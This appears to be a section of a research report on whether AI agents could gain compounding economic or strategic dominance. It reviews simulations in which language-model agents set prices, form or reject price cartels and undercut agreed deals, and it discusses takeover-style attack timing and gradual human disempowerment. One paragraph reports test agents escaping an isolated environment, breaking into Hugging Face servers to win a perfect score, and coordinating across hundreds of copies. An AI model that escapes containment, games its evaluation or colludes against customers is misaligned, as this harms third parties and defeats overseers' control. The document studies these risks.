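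Rivals can also try to change the conditions that let a lead grow. In further simulations, Sytsma let the follower act once the leader was five times as rich, through measures such as restricting the leader's access to advanced chips. Medium-strength action prevented a hundredfold gap in about two-thirds of the cases without self-improving AI, but in only 6% of those with it. The same action worked better when taken earlier. Rivals have little time to respond to a lead driven by self-improvement and few ways to disrupt it, unlike a lead driven by investment.

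### One dominant AI or many

Much of the debate about advanced AI concerns whether one system could end up in control. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a decisive strategic advantage as a lead large enough to achieve "complete world domination". Sytsma's decisive economic advantage is weaker, because a country can be too rich to catch without being able to compel anyone.

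Bostrom's scenario is easiest to imagine if one AI improves itself very suddenly. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argues that gradual progress could be enough. In Kokotajlo's scenario, AI transforms the world as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times as fast. A lead of 0.3 to 3 years would correspond to about thirty years at the Industrial Revolution's pace, which has historically been enough for one nation to gain a decisive strategic advantage. The leading project keeps its lead partly by hoarding its innovations.

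The argument works only if rivals' copying speeds up less than progress does. Kokotajlo says it fails if innovations also leak ten or more times as fast. The speed-up would then cancel out, as it does for a fading edge. In a later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo reported an important flaw in one of the original post's key arguments, offered an improved version of the argument and recommended leaving the post out of the forum's review of that year's writing.

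A self-improving AI's advantage depends on how long it takes to double its abilities compared with how far behind its rivals are. Suppose a rival follows the same path four months later. If abilities double every four months, the leader is always twice as capable. If they double every month, it is 16 times as capable, and if they double every week, more than 100,000 times. A small head start becomes overwhelming only if the doubling time is much shorter than the gap. For today's closed and open models, Mozilla's estimates gave a ratio of only 1.74.

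That ratio stays constant as long as each doubling takes the same time, however fast the doubling is. It grows only if the doublings keep getting quicker, and it shrinks if they slow down. Positive technology feedback in Sytsma's model is therefore a stronger assumption than it may seem, because each advance must make the next one faster in percentage terms, not just larger.

Doublings may not get that short. If developers need three to six months to train a successor, a four-month lead covers about one generation of models. New data centres and power stations take longer to build. An AI that could improve without retraining, for instance by rewriting the software around its model, might avoid the training delay, but it is unclear how much it could improve this way.

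A leader could also attack its rivals instead of outgrowing them. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in a draft on what they call the polarity problem, model two AIs that reach the same level of ability at different times. The first prepares an attack that would permanently disable the second, while the second prepares a defence. The first prevails if

attack time < lag time + defence time

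If the second AI is four months behind and needs three months to build its defence, a six-month attack by the first AI succeeds. If the defence takes only one month, it is ready in time. How long the AIs take to reach the level where they can start this work doesn't matter, because it delays both equally. If an attack takes less time than a defence, the first AI wins even if the second is only slightly behind.

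Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine someone who expects rivals to lag by months, and attacks and defences to take days. On those assumptions, the chance that one AI prevails is at least 92%. Competition might have eroded the leader's returns eventually, but in this case the attack would come too soon. The simplest version assumes that the first AI attacks as soon as it can, that one attack decides the outcome and that the two AIs cannot bargain. A leader that was unsure of success, or that had more to gain from trade, might not attack.

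Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that people would be safer with many AIs than with one. If each AI had a one-in-ten chance of sharing human values, a single winner would most likely not share them, but a large population would include some AIs that did. They add that a long war among many AIs could kill a great many people.

The case for many AIs grows stronger if the leader's rivals can cooperate. A leader twice as strong as each of five rivals is weaker than any three of them together. If the rivals can see that the leader is pulling away, they have a reason to combine. They could cut off its supplies or share their research. Holding the alliance together is harder than forming it, because the leader can offer any one member a better deal, leaving the others with less combined strength to hold the leader back.

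## How AI agents behave when they compete with each other

The argument that competition limits compounding advantage depends on rival AI agents competing away any extra profit one of them makes. It would fail if the agents together kept prices high, or if one were so much better at business that the others put no pressure on it. Researchers have looked for both problems by having AI systems run competing businesses, nearly always in simulations.

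### A market run by language models

Suppose four firms sell similar drinks to 100 potential customers a day. Each drink costs $1.00 to supply, and a customer who finds all four too expensive buys nothing. If every firm sets the price that earns it the most given what the others charge, they all end up at $1.33, and each sells about 25 drinks and earns $8.15. The price stays above cost because some customers prefer a particular brand and will pay a little more for it. If the four acted as a monopolist, they would charge $2.05. Each would sell 19 drinks but earn $20.11, about two and a half times as much.

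The higher price is hard to sustain. If one firm cuts its price to $1.50 while the others stay at $2.05, it earns about $34 and the others earn about $8 each. Tacit collusion requires every firm to pass up that gain. Economists usually explain this restraint by firms' fear that rivals would retaliate with price cuts.

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) built this market and let language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, set the prices. Each model ran one firm and was instructed to maximise its long-run profit. It was given every firm's prices and its own sales and profit for the last 20 rounds, plus a short note it had written to itself. The models could not communicate, and their instructions did not mention undercutting or coordination.

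Lee used the cheapest model from each of four developers: Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and one from DeepSeek. Some markets had four firms on the same model, some had two firms on each of two models, and one had all four models. That makes 11 mixes, and Lee ran each one 20 times for 200 rounds. The outcome measure is the average profit over the last 50 rounds, converted to a share of the monopoly rent, the extra profit that a monopolist would make:

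share of monopoly rent = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A firm that earned $17.60 a day in the drinks market would keep 79% of the rent. A negative share means firms earned less than they would have by competing normally.

| Firms in the market | Share of monopoly rent | Average price | Runs in which prices settled, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Claude | 79% | $1.91 | 19 |
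| 4 Gemini | 72% | $2.29 | 19 |
| 4 DeepSeek | 24% | $1.51 | 14 |
| 4 GPT | −15% | $2.62 | 0 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 92% | $2.08 | 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 73% | $1.82 | 14 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 GPT | 35% | $2.06 | 1 |
| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 33% | $1.56 | 16 |
| 2 Claude, 2 GPT | −4% | $1.55 | 3 |
| 2 GPT, 2 DeepSeek | −11% | $1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 2% | $1.41 | 5 |

Firms run by Claude or Gemini kept most of the monopoly rent when they competed against copies of themselves. The DeepSeek average combines two outcomes. In half the runs, the firms undercut one another a cent at a time until prices were near the competitive level, and in the other half, prices settled well above it.

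The GPT firms earned very little because their prices were usually too high, not because they competed hard. In 14 of their 20 runs, prices drifted to between $2.80 and $3.20, so high that many customers bought nothing. On average, customers were worse off than they would have been with a monopolist.

The opening price explains much of the difference between models. Gemini started at exactly $3.00 in every run and Claude at exactly $2.50, both above the monopoly price. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds before almost levelling off. After that, Gemini firms that were newly undercut by a rival lowered their own price in the next round only 22% of the time, compared with 18% for Claude and 31% for DeepSeek.

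High prices therefore survived with little of the retaliation that is supposed to protect them. A more aggressive competitor might have charged $1.50 and taken most of the customers, at least until the others reacted. Rivals this passive would be an opportunity for an acquisitive AI agent and would do little to hold it back.

### Mixing the models

Lee found that firms kept 31% of the rent on average in markets with different models and 40% in same-model markets, a difference small enough to be chance. It seems reasonable to expect tacit collusion to be harder between different models, because a firm can more easily predict a rival that reasons as it does. The effect of mixing depended on which models were combined. Adding Gemini to a DeepSeek market tripled the share of rent that firms kept, because Gemini opened at a high price and prices stopped falling at a higher level. Claude opened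 lower and followed DeepSeek's prices down.

Only the market with all four models was clearly more competitive than the same-model average, and half of its runs ended near the competitive price. This gives some support to the argument that competition caps an advantage, but the one GPT firm in that market kept prices moving, so the result may be due as much to GPT's erratic pricing as to the variety of models. Prices settled in 102 of the 120 runs without GPT and in 11 of the 100 with it. Most of the effects of particular pairings are also not statistically significant after correcting for testing seven mixes at once.

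Gemini raised prices but earned the least of the three models that kept prices above the competitive level. In the Gemini and DeepSeek market, the Gemini firms charged $1.85 and the DeepSeek firms $1.79. In the drinks example, that six-cent difference gave a DeepSeek firm about $18.60 a day and a Gemini firm about $15.20. Claude also earned more than Gemini when the two competed, and all three earned more than GPT. Economists call this pattern price leadership, in which the leader keeps the price up and loses customers to followers who charge slightly less.

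Tacit collusion stops competition from eroding returns, but the colluding firms share the gain fairly evenly. Four Claude agents that keep prices at $1.91 earn about the same as one another, and they all earn more than agents in competitive markets, at their customers' expense.

Lee cautions that the ranking of models won't last, because developers replace them every few months, and that larger models may behave differently. The experiment also used only one prompt.

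### Earlier pricing programs and German petrol stations

Lee's market comes from a study that Emilio Calvano and three colleagues published in 2020. Two programs set prices in that market without language or instructions about strategy, and they learned by trial and error alone to keep prices above the competitive level. If one cut its price, the other punished it with a cut of its own, and then both returned to the high price.

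Earlier pricing programs needed about a million rounds to learn to charge high prices. At one price change an hour, that is 114 years, so critics doubted that the result mattered to real firms. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, put more modern programs into the same market, and some reached high prices in about 50,000 rounds, or just under six years. In 36% of the cases Frick tested, the threat of punishment made undercutting unprofitable. In the rest, undercutting would typically have gained a firm only a few hundredths of a percent.

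Language models settle on prices much faster. In 2024 Sara Fish and colleagues gave Calvano's market to agents based on GPT-4, which reached high prices within a few dozen rounds without communicating. Seemingly harmless changes to the prompt's wording affected how high the prices went. In most of Lee's markets, the runs that settled did so within 30 rounds, or little more than a day at one price change an hour.

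The best-known evidence from real businesses is a study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and colleagues. According to Frick, profit margins rose by almost a third when nearby competitors both adopted pricing software, and didn't change significantly when only one of them did. The rise took a couple of years. If the argument for a cap were right, the second station to adopt would have competed away the first one's advantage.

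High prices can also appear when neither firm is trying to sustain them. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (Cho and Williams, 2024) models two firms that care only about today's profit and cannot threaten or reward each other. Each firm keeps estimating how its rival's price responds to its own.

Suppose a firm sells 10 − 2p + r units, where p is its price and r is its rival's, and production costs nothing. If both firms treat the other's price as fixed, both end up charging $3.33. But a firm that expects its rival to match any price it sets thinks it will sell 10 − 2p + p, or 10 − p, units. Its best price is then $5, which is also what a monopolist would charge.

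The belief can start by accident, when the two prices happen to rise together a few times. Each firm concludes that the other is following it, and both raise their prices, which seems to confirm the conclusion. Near the monopoly price the pattern fades, and the firms undercut each other until prices return to $3.33. Cho and Williams show that these episodes recur with two firms but vanish as the number of firms grows.

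### How the owner sets up the agent

The same language model can compete fiercely or hardly at all, depending on what information its owner gives it. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested this mainly in a market where two firms sell identical products and the cheaper one gets every customer. Theory predicts that prices in such a market will end up close to cost, and they did with most of the standard learning programs tested.

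In one set-up, two language model agents chose new prices every round and saw the full record of past prices, including each other's. They kept prices high, and customers got only 15% of the total benefit from the trade. In another, the model saw only a summary of its own results and revised its pricing every 25 or 50 rounds. Prices fell almost to cost, and customers got 95% of the benefit.

Bichler and colleagues then changed one feature at a time in a market more like Lee's. Hiding the rival's price, or replacing the full record with a summary, cut the rise in prices by roughly half. They ran each change only five times, and the results varied a lot between runs. Still, an owner who just wants a well-informed agent could end up with one that doesn't compete.

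Pairs of agents with different set-ups earned lopsided profits. In one run, an agent stayed at the highest allowed price for the last 100 rounds. Its rival matched that price two-thirds of the time, splitting the customers, and undercut it by one step the other third, taking them all. The rival earned about two-thirds of the profit. Adding firms did not reliably lower prices. In a single run with four agents that saw the full record, all four stayed at the highest price from round 74 onwards.

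Language models also earned more than some older learning programs by reacting faster. An agent that saw only summaries took 71% to 72% of the profit over 2,000 rounds against each of four such programs, mostly by charging slightly less. The older programs would have needed at least 100,000 rounds to settle at a competitive price.

The advantage disappeared against programs that used the rival's visible price to calculate what every other price would have earned. One of these programs took 71% of the profit from the type of agent that saw the full record. This kind of speed advantage lasts only until a rival gets better feedback.

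### Agents that can write to each other

In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by Andon Labs, agents can exchange messages, unlike those in the pricing experiments. Each agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year, and all the machines stand at the same location. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), from Vending Times, describes a July 2026 round in which the agents could email one another under pseudonyms and began to coordinate prices once they learned where they would be competing.

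The agents were paying $1.50 per bottle for drinks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026). It gave up one cent per bottle and became the cheapest seller. Price-fixing between people is also often unstable, because each seller can gain by slightly undercutting the agreed price.

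Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time, as Andon Labs reports in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). A model's willingness to collude can thus change completely from one version to the next, so conclusions about how AI agents compete will need frequent updating.

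Andon Labs also ran three newer models alone and against one another. The table shows the average money each model had at the end of the simulated year.

| Model | Alone | Competing at one location |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

The three models together ended with 22% less when they competed, and the best finished 33% ahead of the worst, compared with 56% in the solo test. Competition seems to have reduced profits and narrowed the gap without eliminating either. The comparison is rough because the arena results come from only four games and the arena differs from the solo test in other ways besides the presence of rivals.

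### When one agent is better than the others

Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026) simulated a freelance job market in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*. In each of 100 rounds, clients post 16 jobs, each with a budget, and an agent can either bid for work or spend the round training. Clients prefer low bids and good reputations. Eight language models competed with two programs that followed fixed rules.

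| Agent | Market share | Earnings | Average winning bid, as a share of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15.0% | $727 | 55% |
| GPT-5 | 14.2% | $703 | 74% |
| GLM-4.5 | 13.0% | $649 | 78% |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.7% | $587 | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9% | $494 | 73% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 9.9% | $458 | 79% |
| Kimi K2 | 9.6% | $443 | 76% |
| Specialist (fixed rules) | 7.1% | $375 | 91% |
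| Greedy (fixed rules) | 5.2% | $284 | 80% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.7% | $212 | 86% |

These shares look fairly even, but each agent could do only three jobs at a time, which capped its share at 3 of the 16 jobs in a round, or 19%. The leader had already reached four-fifths of that limit. Human freelancers are naturally limited in this way, but an AI agent can run more copies of itself.

Chiu and colleagues examined the effect of limiting how many jobs an agent can take on at once, in a simpler market with 100 agents that acted at random. When the limit was higher, the agents with the best reputations won a disproportionate share of the jobs. A single agent could dominate if there was only one type of job. Having more types of job reduced inequality, because an agent builds its reputation separately in each. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone gets the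 same) to 1 (one agent gets everything), fell from 0.70 with one type of job to 0.24 with 64.

When the platform revealed the previous round's winning bids, agents undercut one another, pay kept falling and they spent less time training. Bichler and colleagues, by contrast, found that agents in a market with two sellers charged more when they could see their rival's price. The difference may come from the type of market and the number of competitors. Here, ten agents bid for separate jobs, and an agent that loses a job earns nothing from it, while a shop that charges too much still makes some sales.

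An agent's success depended partly on its prompt. Agents prompted to assess their own skills, watch their rivals and plan ahead won 1.5 times the market share of agents with the same underlying model and standard prompts, but this kind of advantage is easy to copy.

The differences between models were much larger in Bazaar, an auction test by Ahmed, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?*. A seller offers a product and a price to each of 24 customers in every round, without knowing what they value, and each customer takes the best offer. The 11 language models did not play against one another. Each faced the same three simple programs, which raise their profit margin after winning a customer and lower it after losing one. (*CoffeeBench* (2026) uses a similar design for a simulated coffee trade, where the model being tested runs one of six firms and the same fixed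 model runs the other five.)

Profits ranged from $266 for GPT-5.4 with reasoning off to $2,976 for Claude Opus 4.6 at a very high reasoning setting. At high effort, GPT-5.4 earned $1,936, 7.3 times what it earned with reasoning off. Rivals could pay for the same setting, so the advantage would last only if computing power were scarce or the rivals' owners were unwilling to pay.

Winning more customers didn't guarantee more profit. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 78% of its auctions and Opus 4.6 won 68%, but Opus earned more because it charged more each time. Even the best model made less than a third of what a seller with perfect knowledge of the customers could have made, so a future agent could do much better. Thompson sampling, a standard learning method from 1933, earned $1,426, which beat 9 of the 21 combinations of model and setting.

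Midway through the game, half the customers changed their preferences without warning. The two models that had improved fastest until then, GPT-5.3 and Opus 4.5, were among the slowest to adapt. Their share of auctions won fell by an average of 19 percentage points and did not recover. An advantage based on knowing customers' preferences can disappear when those preferences change, even if rivals do nothing to erode it.

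### Simulated companies

In *Market-Bench* (Zheng, Duan and colleagues, 2026), twenty language models each start with $22,500, bid against one another for stock, and then set prices and write advertising slogans. Profits from one step let an agent buy more stock in the next, whereas earnings in the job market do not help an agent win more work.

A few models made large profits early and stayed ahead. On average over ten runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro made $36,589, while the median model made about $1,650. Gemini would therefore have finished with about two and a half times as much money as a typical competitor. But the simulation lasts only six steps, and the competitors ranged from leading models to small ones that could barely take part, including one that never submitted a valid bid. The result shows how far a strong agent can get ahead of weak rivals in a short time, but it is little evidence of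 how agents of similar ability would compete.

*CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) is a longer simulation in which eight firms start with $500,000 in cash each and operate for 500 days. A different language model runs each firm. Every week it revises its decisions on prices, stock and advertising, and it can also pay for research or extra capacity. Yan, Huo and colleagues ran 27 of these markets, and in most of them a program with fixed rules replaced one of the models.

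Competition was severe. Of the 216 results, 145 were losses and 16 were bankruptcies. Only three models made money on average: GPT-6 Astra ($117,000), GPT-5.6 Sol ($98,000) and Qwen 3.8 Max ($8,000). The program with fixed rules lost $47,000 on average, less than any of the other five models. Doubao Seed 1.8 lost $435,000 and went bankrupt in more than a third of its runs.

Most firms' profits disappeared, as the argument for a cap predicts, but the two best models kept theirs. Much of what the others lost went on advertising, research and capacity that did not bring in enough sales to pay for itself, much like the losers' spending in a contest. Yan and colleagues suggest that the successful models were better at cutting spending when demand fell. Astra, for example, repeatedly reduced unused stock and capacity.

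The AI models Astra and Sol affected their rivals in opposite ways. Yan and colleagues compared each market with the same market in which the fixed-rule program ran the model's firm. Astra improved its firm's result by $116,000 and the combined result of the seven other firms by $350,000. Sol improved its firm's result by $132,000 but lowered the others' combined result by $221,000. Sol took more customers from its rivals, whereas Astra's rivals tended to cut their spending by more than they lost in sales. An agent's own profit is therefore not enough to tell whether it came at competitors' expense.

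The rivals responded to one another. Doubao tended to follow DeepSeek V4 Pro's prices and sometimes went lower, and Claude Sonnet 5 spent more on product development when it faced Sol. Neither response helped much. Copying a price or spending more on research does not reproduce the judgement that makes a rival profitable. Sonnet's results were $196,000 worse in markets with Sol than in those with the fixed-rule program, the largest such loss in the study.

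Yan and colleagues did not establish exactly what caused these effects. They measured 56 effects of one model on another, and only four were reasonably stable across repeated runs. The overall ranking was more reliable and did not change when they averaged three repetitions of the markets with the same starting conditions.

### What the experiments leave out

Firms can't reinvest their profits in the markets studied by Lee and by Bichler and colleagues, so a firm that earns more in one round starts the next in the same position as its rivals. Market-Bench allows reinvestment but ends after six steps. CEO Arena comes closest to the compounding that worries people, since a firm can spend its profits on research and capacity for more than a year. Even there, Astra's average gain was only 23% of its starting cash. The final totals also don't show whether the leader's advantage was growing or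 shrinking by the end.

Agents in these experiments can follow a rival's prices or respond to its products, but they cannot see its prompt or private records. A losing firm also cannot switch to the winner's model, as a real business often could. The experiments therefore probably make differences in ability look more durable than they would be if the models were available to everyone. New versions of a model can also close a gap quickly. On Andon Labs' solo vending test, Grok 4.3 finished the year with $35, while Grok 4.7, three versions later, finished with $10,537.

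**Entry.** No new firms enter any of these competitions, even when firms in CEO Arena go bankrupt. This matters most for the evidence of tacit collusion, because high profits ought to attract newcomers. Suppose, using Lee's demand formula, that the four drinks firms charge $2.05 and a fifth firm with an equally good product enters at $1.50. If the others don't react, the newcomer earns about $32 a day and each of the four drops from $20 to about $7, which is less than they earned when they were competing. If the newcomer also charges $2.05, the original firms still earn about $17 each. Entry therefore threatens the high price only if the newcomer undercuts it, and Claude and Gemini agents mostly didn't undercut.

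In *Make Me a Million-Bench*, Andon Labs had three leading models each start five real online businesses with their own bank accounts. Each business had $1,000, as Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*. After 77 hours, all 15 had lost money, and they had made 12 sales in total. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with an average loss of $89, though it made no sales. The businesses sold different things, from funeral programmes to messages from Santa, so they hardly competed with each other, and 77 hours is little time to find customers.

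The evidence from real markets with competing algorithms involves older software. Besides the German petrol stations, Lee cites a study of Amazon sellers whose automatic price changes looked like tacit collusion. In both cases, the algorithms' prices did not reflect fierce competition.

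## Gains of one agent and gains of AI agents as a group

Even if competition kept every AI agent from getting far ahead of the others, the agents as a group could still get far ahead of people. Copying, market entry and outbidding erode the differences between competitors who can match one another, but anyone too slow to match them falls behind however hard the leaders compete.

Suppose ten equally able AI agents manage 5% of a country's business assets, half a percent each, and people manage the rest. Whenever one agent finds a better way to set prices or choose suppliers, the other nine copy it within a week, so no agent gains noticeably on the others. Some years later the ten agents manage 60% of the assets, or 6% each. As a group, they have gone from managing one dollar for every 19 that people manage to managing three for every two.

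If the agents' assets grow ten percentage points a year faster than the rest, this takes about 34 years. Even without faster growth, it takes 17 years if owners shift 5% of the remaining human-managed money to the agents each year.

Excess returns would not show the gains of AI agents as a group, because they measure each firm's performance against a typical competitor's, and once AI agents run most firms, that competitor is run by an AI agent too. Similarly, American manufacturers founded around 1900 remained leaders as a generation even as individual companies lost their positions.

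Copying also helps the group. Suppose ten agents each find a different improvement every year that adds a tenth of a percentage point to returns. Each gains a tenth of a point a year on human managers if they all keep their improvements secret, but a full point if they copy one another. The argument for a cap depends on rivals having similar ability, and the closer the agents are in ability, the more easily they can pool their gains this way.

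### Who gets what the agents compete away

Suppose a snack costs a human vending operator $1.00 to sell, including a normal return on the machines, and costs an AI-run operator 70 cents. The table shows who gets the 30 cents that AI saves.

| Sellers | Price | Buyer saves | Seller's extra profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human operators only | $1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| One AI-run operator undercutting human operators | $0.99 | 1 cent | 29 cents |
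| Ten AI-run operators competing hard | $0.70 | 30 cents | 0 |
| Ten AI-run operators holding the price up | $0.99 | 1 cent | 29 cents |

Competition among the ten AI-run operators determines whether buyers or sellers get the saving, but not who runs the machines. Human operators lose money whether the price is 99 cents or 70 cents, so they leave the trade. They could stay only if the AI-run operators kept the price at $1.00 or more. Tacit collusion at that level would cost buyers money but slow the shift from people to AI.

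The extra profit goes to the company's owner, not the agent, unless the agent controls its own budget. Agents that compete for owners' business may not earn much in fees either. Suppose ten agents manage $60 billion of a country's $100 billion in business assets, and running them costs $30 million a year. A 1% annual fee would bring in $600 million, but any agent could win clients by charging less, and fees would fall towards 0.05%. The agents would then control most of the country's business assets while earning just enough to pay for their computing power.

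### Exact copies at an auction

Intense competition between identical agents can remove their incentive to compete. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) studies a market in which AI agents complete a task in steps. At each step, an agent buys the unfinished work at auction, improves it and sells it to the next agent. The agent that finishes the job collects the customer's payment.

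Suppose an agent expects to spend 10 cents on computing power and then resell the work for $1.00. The work is worth 90 cents to it. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the next-highest bid. If the only rival is an exact copy, both bid 90 cents, and the winner pays 90 cents and earns nothing. If the rival instead needs 15 cents of computing power, it bids 85 cents, and the first agent wins, pays 85 cents and keeps 5 cents.

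An agent facing its own copy therefore has no strict reason to bid, because staying out also earns nothing and carries no risk. Gemp and colleagues add that no rational owner would copy their own agent, since the copy would reduce its profit, and that owners will try to stop others from copying it. Even with no excess return, an ordinary business such as the vending operator still earns the competitive norm of 8% on its machines, whereas the agent at the auction only recovers its costs.

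Having no rival is also a problem, because a sole bidder pays next to nothing for the work. Gemp and colleagues simulated a chain of translation agents with one agent per link. The agents early in the chain could not sell their work for enough to cover their costs, so they left, and trade collapsed. Trade recovered when several agents with slightly different costs competed for each link. With two agents per link, only two of the four bidding methods worked reliably, but with four per link, all of them did.

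As competition increased, the agents' profit margins fell and more of the customer's tasks were completed. In a simulated market for research, agents running on a small Google model succeeded on 73% of questions and still made a profit. The same model working alone succeeded on 48%, and a larger model on 79% at about ten times the cost. So slight differences between agents were enough to keep them competing. But Gemp and colleagues trained each agent to maximise its profit on each transaction separately, and left collusion to future work.

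### Copies that cooperate

Instead of both bidding 90 cents, two copies with the same owner can have one stay out while the other buys the work for almost nothing. Together they keep up to 90 cents that would otherwise have gone to the seller. Copies with different owners have the same temptation, and each may expect the other to hold back because they reason alike. Agents don't have to be copies to cooperate this way, since firms run by Claude and Gemini also kept prices high together in Lee's simulations.

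Agents can also cooperate without being asked. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pearson's *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* describes how they escaped a closed test environment to get a perfect score. METR, an independent evaluator, found in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack. These agents were not competing for customers, so the case is weak evidence about prices, but it is better evidence that agents can act together even when they are supposed to be isolated.

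If copies act together, comparing individual agents is misleading. A thousand copies with $100,000 each would look unremarkable in a ranking of agents by wealth, yet together they would have $100 million to spend on a shared goal. Competition from outsiders could still limit the group's returns, but the copies would not compete away each other's gains.

### Owning wealth and managing it

An AI agent can build up wealth only if the law lets it own things or somebody holds them for it. Argentina's government has proposed a "non-human corporation" that AI agents could run, which could sign contracts and hold assets and would not need shareholders. *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that even the most autonomous version would need a human legal representative, and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations when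 it forms. The proposal was still a bill in late September, according to *Milei busca presentar a Argentina como un “campo de experimentación”* (Culshaw, 2026). Pearson notes that several US states have introduced bills to bar AI from legal personhood.

AI agents might be able to use some wealth without owning it. *How to Count AIs* discusses companies that AI systems run and people own. The owner of a successful one might let the AI use some of the company's assets for its own goals, as a kind of salary. But owners have little natural inclination to do this if they don't share those goals.

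Managing other people's wealth can matter more than owning a small amount. According to the essay *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), investors have limited control over the companies they own, because managers know the business and focus on it while investors divide their attention among many. Owners can usually prevent only the worst abuses. The essay predicts that managers' advantage will grow when they are AI agents that think faster than the owners and work in industries the owners barely understand.

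Competition between agents lets owners dismiss one agent and hire another, but the replacement is still an AI manager. Suppose AI managers earn 8% a year and the best human managers earn 6%. After 30 years, $1 million grows to about $10.1 million with AI managers and $5.7 million with human ones, so an owner would lose a great deal by returning to human managers but almost nothing by switching between AI managers.

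The essay also predicts that people's share of ownership will shrink, as the landed aristocracy's did. In the Industrial Revolution, landowners held most of the capital and dominated politics, but much of the growth came from factories and railways that newcomers built. In the essay's illustration, the original owners lose 1% of value to newcomers in each round of growth, so their share shrinks geometrically. At that rate it halves in 69 rounds.

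How long this takes depends on how much of the returns on people's capital AI agents keep. Suppose everyone earns 8% and reinvests it. If the agents keep 1% of the returns on people's capital, people's share of total capital takes more than 900 years to halve. If they keep 20%, it takes 46 years, and if they keep half, 18 years. At ordinary growth rates, then, AI agents that kept only a small part of the returns would not displace human owners soon. Much faster growth would shorten these times, but only if the law or the owners let AI agents keep those returns.

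### Competition as a reason to hand over control

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose most of their influence over society even if no AI system tries to seize power and none becomes dominant. In the economy, this would happen mainly through competition between firms. As AI makes better and faster decisions about investment and supplies, firms that insist on close human oversight lose ground to firms that don't.

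For example, two firms of equal size might run vending machines with AI agents, but one requires a person to approve every order and price change. The delays cost it two percentage points of return a year. If both firms reinvest their profits, the unsupervised firm is twice as large as the other after 35 years, and the closely supervised share of their combined assets has fallen from a half to a third. If the market speeds up so much that approval costs ten points a year, the same shift takes seven years.

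A firm that supervises its AI agents can catch up with one that doesn't by dropping the approvals. This copying limits the advantage, as expected. The first firm to stop supervising gets no lasting lead because its rivals stop too, but then no firm supervises its agents. Investors may speed this up by moving money to whichever firm grows faster.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the loss of human involvement matters because the economy serves people partly because it depends on them. Wages and other payments for labour have stayed at about 60% of US output for more than a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. If AI does the work, this income disappears unless money from another source replaces it. Firms and workers may stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, which makes that replacement more likely.

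In the milder version, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people may live better than they do now. A family whose income doubles while the economy grows tenfold is richer, but its share of the economy has fallen by four-fifths, and AI systems make most of the decisions about the rest. In the more severe version, AI-run businesses bid up the price of land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities.

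Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI-run businesses and sharing out the money would move the problem to the state. Governments have had to pay attention to their citizens partly because they needed their taxes, work and military service, and states funded by oil revenue tend to be less responsive. A government funded by taxes on AI-run businesses would need its citizens less, while they would come to depend on it for their income. Competition between countries would also push each government to give AI more authority.

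The change could start before AI agents work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a paper on how people use AI assistants, suggests that workers will probably compete first against teams of people and AI. Such teams could win by being cheaper or faster even if their decisions drift away from what their human members value.

### Would people really lose out?

The forum post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes the most developed reply, arguing that competition gives AI systems no reason to own capital. An owner can compete by letting an agent earn as much as possible without supervision and still keep all the money. If AI systems receive no wages, all income goes to owners of capital, who are people. If they are paid, competition may push their wages down to the cost of computing power, because it is easy to make more AI workers. If wages stay high, governments can tax them at more than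 50%.

This is a strong objection to the idea that AI agents will soon own most wealth, and it fits the ten agents that earn only their running costs. It is less reassuring for most people, since few own much capital. According to the post, wealth and power are expected to concentrate among a few business owners and officials. It is implausible, on this view, that those few would lose power too if AI systems do what these people want, because they could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading and would be few enough to reach an agreement. The post is presented as rough notes, and its guess is that everyone losing power in this way is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

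The post also makes the best case it can for the opposite view. In its scenario, about 20 leading AI developers compete for customers who prefer flattering AI systems to truthful ones. People come to accept that their AI spends some resources on its own preferences. More cautious people put their money in stocks and keep some control, but they start fewer AI businesses, so their share shrinks. Competition favours owners who give up more control, even though humanity as a whole loses.

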